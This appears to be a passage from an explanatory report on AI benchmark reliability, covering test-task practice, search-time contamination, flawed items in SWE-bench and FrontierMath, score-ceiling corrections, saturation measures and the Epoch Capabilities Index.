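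Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, some older models were given the practice and compared with the same models without it. The models with practice led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. These leads disappeared when both groups were given further practice.

The second experiment changed the question format. ARC and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice benchmarks, are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring, but they led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag when the prompt listed lettered options, as MMLU does. Scoring MMLU by answer text cut their lead there from 6.8 points to less than 1. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so newer models had apparently become better at answering lettered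 questions without knowing more for the same amount of computation.

The evidence that nothing else improved is less precise. A second statistical model separates the effect of practice from other effects of an AI model's date. It put those other effects at 0.0 points on GSM8K with a standard error of 3.2, so a real improvement of about 6 points would still fit the data. Models trained on both English and Chinese also led those trained mainly on English, by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal practice removed that lead too. Differences between families of models may therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of date.

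The comparison also holds computation constant, so its results are not evidence against progress that came from using more computation. Scores still rose steadily with computation after equal practice. The comparison also leaves out savings for users. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of training computation, but it is about a ninth of the size, which makes it far cheaper to run.

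Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that equal practice also changed rankings, moving models by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and by up to 21. In the train-before-test study, Zhang and colleagues found that such preparation made rankings agree more closely for 274 of 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Preparing the models equally also raised the share of variation in scores explained by a single underlying factor from 70% to 86%. This strengthens the case for a common capability scale, but only for equally prepared models, and published scores come from models that were not equally prepared.

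### Distortion or real ability

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model practice on test tasks, rather than banning such practice. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. They note that the organizers didn't ban this training, and that athletes came to see it as an excellent way to prepare.

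That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether the practice taught the models anything useful. On MMLU, the case for a distortion is strong, because people read the score as a measure of knowledge and changing the format removed the newer models' lead. GSM8K is harder to judge, because a model that learns to work through arithmetic problems has gained an ability, whichever stage of training taught it. Training an older model on 600,000 practice problems may also teach it that ability rather than reveal one it already had. The older and newer models would then score equally well even if the newer ones had been better at mathematics before the adjustment.

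*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a way to prepare models that is meant to teach them less. In a preliminary test, one small model's score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of its 1,000 practice examples. The paper's method instead uses reinforcement learning, first on a single problem with a known answer and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. In the second stage, the model gets a reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts.

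In published results, fine-tuned reasoning models scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After all of them went through the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task. However, the 27-point figure came from the models' own papers, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the gap.

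A more basic objection is that the method briefly trains the base model with reinforcement learning, which is how several of the models compared with it gained their advantage. If the base model then catches up, the training may have uncovered an existing ability or quickly taught a new one. The lack of answer keys favors the first explanation, because the model received almost no outside information about mathematics. But a model can improve by practicing on its own attempts, much as a chess program can improve by playing against itself. Some models, which had trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, also kept a lead, and Wang and Heckel accept that this kind of training can add reasoning ability.

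Gains from practice on test-like tasks count as progress in what people could do with the best model released each year, provided that users' tasks resemble the test. Those gains should be excluded from claims about how much more ability developers get from the same computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of computation. Giving models equal practice reduced that improvement from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, measured as area on their charts.

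Whether practice on a test's format improves anything else matters most when someone uses a benchmark trend to predict progress on work that no benchmark covers. If practice improves only performance on the tested format, benchmark scores rise faster than performance on that other work. If most developers adopt such practice in the same year, the one-time rise in scores also makes progress falsely appear to accelerate.

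Preparing all models equally before a test may also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats developers as players in a game who can train for the test. With current benchmarks, the game has no stable outcome, where every developer is content with its own strategy. If evaluators tune all models before the test, the game has exactly one stable outcome under mild conditions, and that outcome ranks models by their underlying quality. This result supports claims about rankings rather than trends.

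### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can find answers during the test that were not in its training data, so an early training cut-off does not prevent contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. A search may return URLs that contain the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages that give context for the question and narrow the search, or a page with both the question and its answer, which the agent can simply copy.

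In Cursor's experiment with SWE-bench Multilingual, access to the projects' history and the web added at least 8 points to the apparent gain from one Claude model to a newer one. Both models had the same access, so the newer one apparently made more use of it.

If an agent can solve a share p of the items without help, and finds the answers to a share f of the others, its score is:

p + (1 − p)f

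Suppose that p stays at 50% for two years while f rises from 2% to 20%, because more answers are online and newer agents search better. The score rises from 51% to 60%, even though the agents have not become better at solving the problems. A benchmark of web research should reward the ability to search, but finding a published answer key is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a question that no one has answered yet.

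### Small open models and closed training data

The planted-item experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and those that trained models from scratch used much smaller ones. Their results are difficult to apply to leading models because larger models memorize more from each copy of a test item, while training on more text reduces each copy's effect. Developers now train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Llama 3 8B, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 94 times the amount the ratio suggests for a model of its size. The effect of a leak also depends on when it occurs in training, and outsiders rarely know whether or when a developer used a particular document.

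The equal-practice comparison of old and new models ends in June 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Extending it to today's leading models would require fine-tuning them, and Zhang and colleagues point out that some companies don't easily allow this. Many newer benchmarks also lack practice material, so even an evaluator with full access to a model would first have to write or collect some.

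## Audits of test questions, and what happens near the top score

The methods described so far mostly assume that the answer key is correct. If a key is wrong, or a test rejects good answers, even a perfect model can fail the item, so the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could get, is below 100%. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading faults, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4".

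Faults in test questions distort trends more than rankings because they can lower the highest achievable score. Nobody notices this limit while scores are around 20%, but it can hold scores down once they reach 80%.

### Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench (2023) draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and the model's own fix must pass hidden tests. Many of the original tests were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

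By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. Its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

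In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description at all. One original repair had fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

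OpenAI's reviewers considered 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass. If those 82 cannot be passed and the other 418 are sound, the highest possible score is 83.6%, which is close to an earlier best score of 80.9%. But in Vals AI's runs, the best model reached 97% in September 2026. It failed only about 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

### Repairs recalled from memory

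A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the software being repaired.

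OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the official repair and had 15 turns to get details from each model, while another model rated how much the answers revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair from a fragment of the task description. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its repair when given only the task's ID. Because GPT-5 could see the repairs, OpenAI also checked that the questions had not revealed too much about them.

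This is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. Although OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflect training exposure, it tested three models from about the same time, so it did not measure an increase. Newer models may also be better at predicting what a project's maintainers would have written, which is a real but narrow skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

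### A score above the ceiling

SWE-bench Pro also takes its tasks from the histories of real projects, but the tasks are longer. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks under a researcher's supervision, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, which gave a count of 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark.

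The best model scored 80.3%, although the ceiling should be 70% if 30% of the tasks are broken. This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. Their tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete repair passes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the reviewing agents judged it so in 4.1%. If these tasks are not counted as broken, the ceiling rises to between 75% and 77%.

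That is still below 80.3%, so models must also have passed some tasks with other faults. They may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the reviewers may have been too harsh. Memory is probably a smaller factor here than on Verified, because OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

A simple equation shows what the published score can still support:

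published score = (1 − e) × s + e × g

If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and a model's published score is 80.3%, its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. It would be 72% if the model passed every broken task, and 100% if it passed about 34% of them.

By the same equation, the starting score of 23.3% corresponds to at most 33% on sound tasks, so the gain on those tasks was at least 39 points. Unless most of that gain came from recall, models clearly got much better at SWE-bench Pro in those eight months. The published gain of 57 points is much less certain.

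### The trouble with checking only failures

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined, or 59.4%. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 kept failing, and unfair tests cause failures. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362.

Checking only failures also misses tests that are too lenient. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 items, but strict tests rejected 10 good answers and lenient tests accepted 10 bad ones. These errors cancel out, so the score of 70 is correct. An evaluator who reviews only the failures will find the 10 rejected answers and wrongly raise the score to 80.

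If evaluators do this for the newest model but leave older scores unchanged, they overstate progress by 10 points. This is a real risk because people tend to audit a benchmark when current models stop improving on it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a mild case. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. In January 2026, Epoch corrected the wording of one Tier 4 problem, worth 2.1 points, and reran it only for models that had scored above 10%. Skipping the weaker models was sensible because they had little chance of solving the problem, but it meant that only the stronger models could benefit from the new wording. A second problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch could regrade the models' stored answers.

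The filter for SWE-bench Pro covered passes as well as failures, which exposed lenient tests. However, the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the count leaves out any faults in the other 445. Reviewing a random sample would avoid this. If reviewers found 30 broken tasks in a random sample of 100, the estimated error rate would be 30%, give or take 9 points.

A benchmark's known error rate also depends on how thoroughly it has been checked. A benchmark from 2021 with no known errors may never have been audited with current tools. OpenAI notes that AI agents now make flaws much easier to find. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that checks tasks one by one for missing specifications, hidden dependencies and limited grading. Epoch AI launched an auditing initiative called Benchmark Reviews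 in October 2026, meant to provide consistent information on benchmark quality, as Elliot Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to early research level. Epoch added 50 research problems as Tier 4 in July 2025. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed.

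In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes in the new version, which came out on 12 June:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
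| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Bogaart and colleagues describe the errors as "small but critical". The models ranked in a similar order on the new version, but all scores were higher. Claims about rankings based on version 1 therefore mostly still hold. However, a chart that joins the two versions shows a jump in June 2026 caused by the change of version rather than by better models.

A model can do the mathematics correctly and still be marked wrong because the problem contains an error. One of the published sample problems had a mistake in its wording, and the grader marked several models wrong even though they had correctly solved the problem as printed.

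### Correcting for broken items and for guessing

If a model fails every broken item, g in the equation above is zero, and the score on sound items is:

corrected score = published score / (1 − error rate)

Epoch AI rescales version 1 scores in this way for its Epoch Capabilities Index, using error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, so a score of 30% on the old Tier 4 becomes 50%.

GPT-5 Pro's scores on both versions can be used to check the formula. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 6 of the 48 private problems in version 1, or 12.5%, so the formula predicts 20.8% on version 2. Epoch ran the model on version 2 in June 2026, and it solved 8 of 41 problems, or 19.5%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that copies Epoch's data.

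The close match could be luck, since the new score is based on only 41 problems and has a standard error of about 6 points. The January 2026 regrading also credited GPT-5 Pro with solving a problem. If that raised its old score to 7 of 48, the prediction becomes 24.3%. In November 2025, Epoch also made the limit on how much text a model may process ten times larger, probably after GPT-5 Pro's first run.

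The formula assumes that broken items, once corrected, are as hard as the rest, so its prediction can be too low if they are easier. Take a model that solved 17 of the 48 old problems, or 35%. The formula predicts 59% on the new version. Epoch's rate of 40% implies that 19 of the 48 were faulty. If the model failed all 19, it solved 17 of the 29 sound problems. Version 2 keeps those 29 and adds the 12 corrected ones. If the model solved the same 17 and all 12 corrected problems, it would score 29 of 41, or 71%. A higher score would mean that something besides the corrections helped, such as the longer text limit or luck between runs. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six problems in each of two runs on version 1, but they were not the same six, and it solved eight in total.

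Multiple-choice tests need a correction at the bottom of the scale too, because guessing earns points. The general formula is:

corrected score = (published score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

Suppose a test has four options per question and wrong answer keys for 10% of its questions. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and a model that always gives the true answer scores 90%. If we rescale the scores so that 25% becomes 0% and 90% becomes 100%, a rise from 40% to 70% becomes a rise from 23% to 69%, a gain of 46 points instead of 30. The correction has an even larger effect on the ratio of the later score to the earlier one, which increases from 1.75 to 3.

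This correction assumes that a model has either learned the answer or picks at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options will get about half of those questions right without having learned the answers. A correct answer never matches a wrong answer key, although a random guess does a quarter of the time. If a model scores 96% on a test whose ceiling is 90%, it has matched some of the wrong keys, which suggests that it memorized them.

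### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025, as henry reports, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. A trend based on these scores crosses versions, because the first comes from version 1 and the second from version 2.

Correcting a score of 5% for an error rate of 40% raises it to about 8%, which lowers the gain from 93 points to 89. On the log-odds scale, the gain falls from 6.6 to 6.1. Models improved enormously on these problems with or without the correction.

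The gain also holds under a harsher assumption. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, the model scored 2%, but 8 of the 48 problems ran into network errors. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%, or 31% after correction, and the gain would still be 66 points.

GPT-6 Astra can be compared more directly with GPT-5 Pro, because both were tested on the same problems, those in version 2. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored 19.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, a rise of 78 points in under a year.

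Exposure might be another explanation, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence against this. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. The difference was not statistically significant, but an unfair advantage would be expected to raise the score on the problems OpenAI could see. This comparison covers GPT-5.4 Pro, not GPT-6 Astra.

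Claims about the pace of progress are more fragile. LLM Reference lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 39.6% on Tier 4 in April 2026, before the revision. Seven weeks later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2, 48 points higher. Corrected for broken problems, GPT-5.5 Pro's score is 66%, which reduces the difference to 22 points. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from the change of version. The test conditions may also have differed, since the LLM Reference page doesn't record who ran GPT-5.5 Pro or how.

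Epoch has since declared Tier 4 saturated, because AI models have now solved every problem in it at least once. This combines successes from different models and runs, so it is less informative about any single model than a score is. The models' solutions have also changed. At launch, models had solved three problems by relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. The grader checks only the final answer, so it would have given both kinds of solution full marks.

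### A slowdown produced by the ceiling

Suppose models gain a steady one unit of log-odds a year on sound items, and the benchmark also has broken items that no model can pass, which limit scores to 80%.

| Year | Score on sound items | Published score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds of published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | | |
| 2 | 73% | 58% | 18 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 88% | 70% | 12 | 0.53 |
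| 4 | 95% | 76% | 6 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 98% | 79% | 2 | 0.13 |

The published gains shrink every year, so someone who didn't know about the ceiling would conclude that progress was ending. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't correct this, because log-odds stretch the scale near 100% and these scores flatten out near 80%. Dividing each published score by 0.8 before converting it restores the steady gain of one unit a year. Part of the slowdown in points would remain even without broken questions, because a model that scores 95% has only 5 points left to gain.

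Progress on SWE-bench Verified may have looked slow for half a year partly because the highest achievable score was below 100%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is an increase of 0.35 in log-odds. If the highest achievable score was 83.6%, the two scores were 89.6% and 96.8% of that maximum, and the increase is 1.25, more than three times as large. But GPT-5.2 had passed 31 of the supposedly impossible tasks, so the true maximum was higher and this correction overstates the increase.

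Corrections also become unstable for scores near the ceiling. If the ceiling were 82% instead of 83.6%, the rise would be 1.94 instead of 1.25. An audit can't determine an error rate to within two points when its reviewers differ by almost seven, as they did on SWE-bench Pro. The correction works well for a score halfway up the scale, where a small mistake in the ceiling hardly changes the result.

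Chance also makes scores near the maximum hard to compare. On Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 later in September. A model with a true success rate of 93% would solve all 41 about one time in twenty, so the two scores are compatible with either no improvement between the models or a large one.

### How many benchmarks have reached this point

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from the reports of large AI developers. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models are too close to tell apart statistically and their scores approach the highest level observed so far. To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

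R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when the five best models have identical scores and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated when its index is 0.7 or more. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated.

The saturation index depends heavily on how its formula counts test items. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, because very large benchmarks would otherwise have tiny standard errors. A test with 500 items therefore counts as if it had about 22. If the best model on it scores 95% and the fifth best 91%, the index is 0.76, which means high saturation. With all 500 items in the formula, the index is 0.002, the lowest category. When the researchers recalculated the index for their whole set using the full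 number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although most moved only to a neighboring one and the order of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks may therefore stop separating the best models within two years. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, because more items mean a smaller standard error and a larger R.

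Hiding the test data did not seem to prevent saturation, since private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. The researchers advise against relying on secrecy alone, but their set contained only four private benchmarks. If two of four are saturated, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

Keeping test questions private probably won't delay saturation much, because it prevents models from memorizing the questions but not from learning to solve them. Most of Tier 4 was private, and it still saturated within fourteen months of launch. Private tests are still useful for trend claims because their scores mean more while they are rising, even if they reach the top just as soon.

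Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented quality problems, such as wrong labels, ambiguous questions or contamination. These benchmarks were more saturated than the rest, but they were also almost two years older on average, so the study can't show whether the flaws contributed to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because near-perfect scores on a sound benchmark mean that models have mastered its tasks.

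The index can be high whether models master a benchmark or fail it, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the others solved none. The index for these results is 0.78, so this new and extremely hard benchmark would count as highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and warn against reading a cluster of low scores as success.

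The large jump in difficulty from Tier 4 to the Erdős problems makes progress hard to measure. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems. A better model can gain at most 2.4 points on Tier 4, and the zero scores of four models on the Erdős problems show only that those problems are too hard for them. If a model scores 20% on the Erdős problems next year, these results alone won't show whether that gain is larger or smaller than the one from 5% to 40% on Tier 4.

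## Statistical models that link many tests into one scale

Tier 4 of FrontierMath no longer separates the best models, and the Erdős problems don't yet. To measure progress from one test to the other, researchers need models that did reasonably well on both, or a chain of other tests linked by such models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links dozens of benchmarks at once in this way. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The paper treats each benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question.

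### How the fit works

The method predicts the score of a model on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope α is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard and low when they range from easy to very hard.

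The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program then searches for the values of C, D and α that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. The fit doesn't use release dates or training computation, so it doesn't assume the roughly steady rise in capability over time that appears in the results.

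The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so all the predictions stay the same. Halving every C and D while doubling every α doesn't change the predictions either. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a language test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

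Those two models were at 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper's units. The gap of 0.84 units became 20 points, so one unit is about 24 points. The GPT-4 of March 2023 was at 1.60, which is 0.21 units, or about 5 points, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That puts it at about 125.

Any error in the estimated abilities of the two fixed models affects the rest of the scale. If better data showed that GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a tenth smaller than estimated, the published gap would still be 20 points, and every other gap would grow by 11%. A gain of 15 points a year is meaningful only relative to the gap between these two models. The ratio of two rates is safer, because a change of unit affects both equally. Epoch AI likewise says that the slope of a trend in ECI means nothing by itself, but that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress.

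### What averages leave out

Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, while the ECI uses only the average score on each benchmark. The researchers chose averages because many benchmarks don't publish answers question by question. Using averages let them cover a much wider range of difficulty than earlier attempts to apply the theory to language models.

Using average scores also has drawbacks. With individual answers, testers can find a question that has become easier relative to the others, perhaps because it leaked, but they can't see this in an average. The fit also ignores how many questions lie behind a score, so a percentage from a few dozen problems counts as much as one from the 14,042 questions of MMLU.

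The weights depend on how benchmark makers divide their questions into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would practically double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Epoch AI's current list has separate entries for FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 but only one for GPQA Diamond, and nothing about mathematics or science justifies that two-to-one weighting.

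### A link worked through

A small example with two tests and three models shows how a link works and how it can fail. Both tests have a slope of 1, and test A has difficulty 0.

| | Test A | Test B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle model | 90% | 20% | 2.20 |
| New model | not tested | 70% | 4.43 |

With a slope of 1, a model's capability is the difficulty of the test plus the log-odds of its score. The old model's log-odds are 0, so its capability is 0. The middle model's score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so its capability is 2.20. Its 20% on test B has log-odds of −1.39, so B's difficulty is 2.20 + 1.39, or 3.58. The new model's 70% on test B has log-odds of 0.85, so its capability is 3.58 + 0.85, or 4.43. The old and new models never took the same test, and only the middle model connects them.

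If the middle model had scored 95% on test A, its capability would have been 2.94, B's difficulty 4.33 and the new model's capability 5.18. A difference of 5 points in one nearly saturated score raises the new model's estimated capability by 0.75, although nothing about the new model has changed. The same difference matters much less in the middle of the scale, where changing the middle model's score on test A from 60% to 65% would raise the new model's estimate by only 0.21.

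In the real fit, many models connect the same pair of tests, so one odd score distorts the scale less. This doesn't help if all the connecting scores are wrong in the same direction. If 5% of test A's items are broken and every model fails them, the middle model's score of 90% means it answered 94.7% of the working items correctly. Correcting for this increases the distance from the old model to the new one from 4.43 to 5.02. Epoch AI rescales scores for guessing and for known error rates, but it can only correct errors that someone has found.

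The connection between two tests can be weak in practice. In an Epoch AI dataset, five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a US mathematics competition. They got between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on the mock exam, so all five were near the top of the first test and the bottom of the second. A score of 2% instead of 1% would raise the log-odds by 0.70. The full index has to link these two tests through benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

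*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because few models do well on them yet.

Even with perfect data, the shape of the curve is a choice. The researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the S-curve (it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4%). Suppose the models in the example above came out a year apart. With the S-curve, progress was steady, with gains of 2.20 from the old model to the middle one and 2.23 from the middle one to the new one. With the straight line and equal slopes, the gains are proportional to the points gained on each test, 40 and then 50, so progress sped up by a quarter. The real index has far more data, but the example shows why a claim of modest acceleration shouldn't rest on the fit alone.

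### The speed-up of 2024

Between 2023 and 2025, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is close to the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or about 13 ECI points. When the researchers fitted two connected lines instead of one, the best break was in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast.

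The researchers also tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up. It detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% with noisy data. The threshold for detection was a doubling of speed, so the 1.95-fold speedup found in the real data fell just short. If speed really doubled in 20 of 100 periods and the method caught every one, a 38% false-alarm rate would produce about 30 false alarms alongside the 20 true ones. The researchers therefore recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to look further, not as proof.

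Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record, and these 17 determine the trend.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Gain after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85-fold | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

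In 2,000 resamplings of the data, the two lines beat a single line about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the criterion. This is fair evidence that the trend was not straight, but weaker evidence of a sudden break, because Epoch didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve that steepens gradually.

Epoch notes that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But the whole interval for the break's date falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The method may explain the mismatch. Its two lines have to meet, so they can't show a sudden jump, and a jump in late 2024 would shift the bend to an earlier date.

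A larger worry is that the index may rate early models too high, which would understate early progress and overstate the later acceleration. Epoch AI puts the GPT-4 of March 2023 at 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, came out 15 months later, so progress between the two was about 3 points a year. If GPT-4 belonged at 114.6, progress would have been about 12 points a year and the later speed-up much smaller. The intervals for early models also tend to extend further down than up. GPT-3.5, for example, is at 118.6, with an interval from 104.3 to 122.2.

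These errors probably don't cancel out across models. Early models share a set of old and mostly easy tests, so a mistake in linking those tests to newer ones would shift all their scores in the same direction. Epoch appears to hold each model's ECI fixed when it resamples the list of models to get intervals for the speed-up, so the intervals would not account for such a mistake. The best models still probably improved faster after 2024 than before, since even the low end of the interval is a 1.3-fold speed-up, but it is much less certain that they improved twice as fast.

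### Progress at equal computation

The paper also uses the scale to estimate how much less computation developers need each year to reach a given capability. It assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of training computation, F:

C = k × ln F + b

In this equation, k measures the benefit of more computation, and b rises when developers train models more efficiently. The researchers estimated an average k of 0.168 from families of Llama models that used the same training method at different sizes. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

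Because k is in an exponent, small errors in k produce large errors in the factor. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. Across the three families, the intervals for the factor range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

The scores may also overstate b. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving models equal practice on test-like tasks removed most of the lead that newer models had over older ones at the same computation. The capability index uses scores obtained without this equal practice, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency may be better preparation for tests. Their comparison ended in June 2024 and covered open base models, so it doesn't show how large this share is among recent leading models.

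### Anthropic's internal index

Developers have begun to use this kind of index in safety decisions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's own version, the Anthropic ECI, which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and tests connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its figures with Epoch's.

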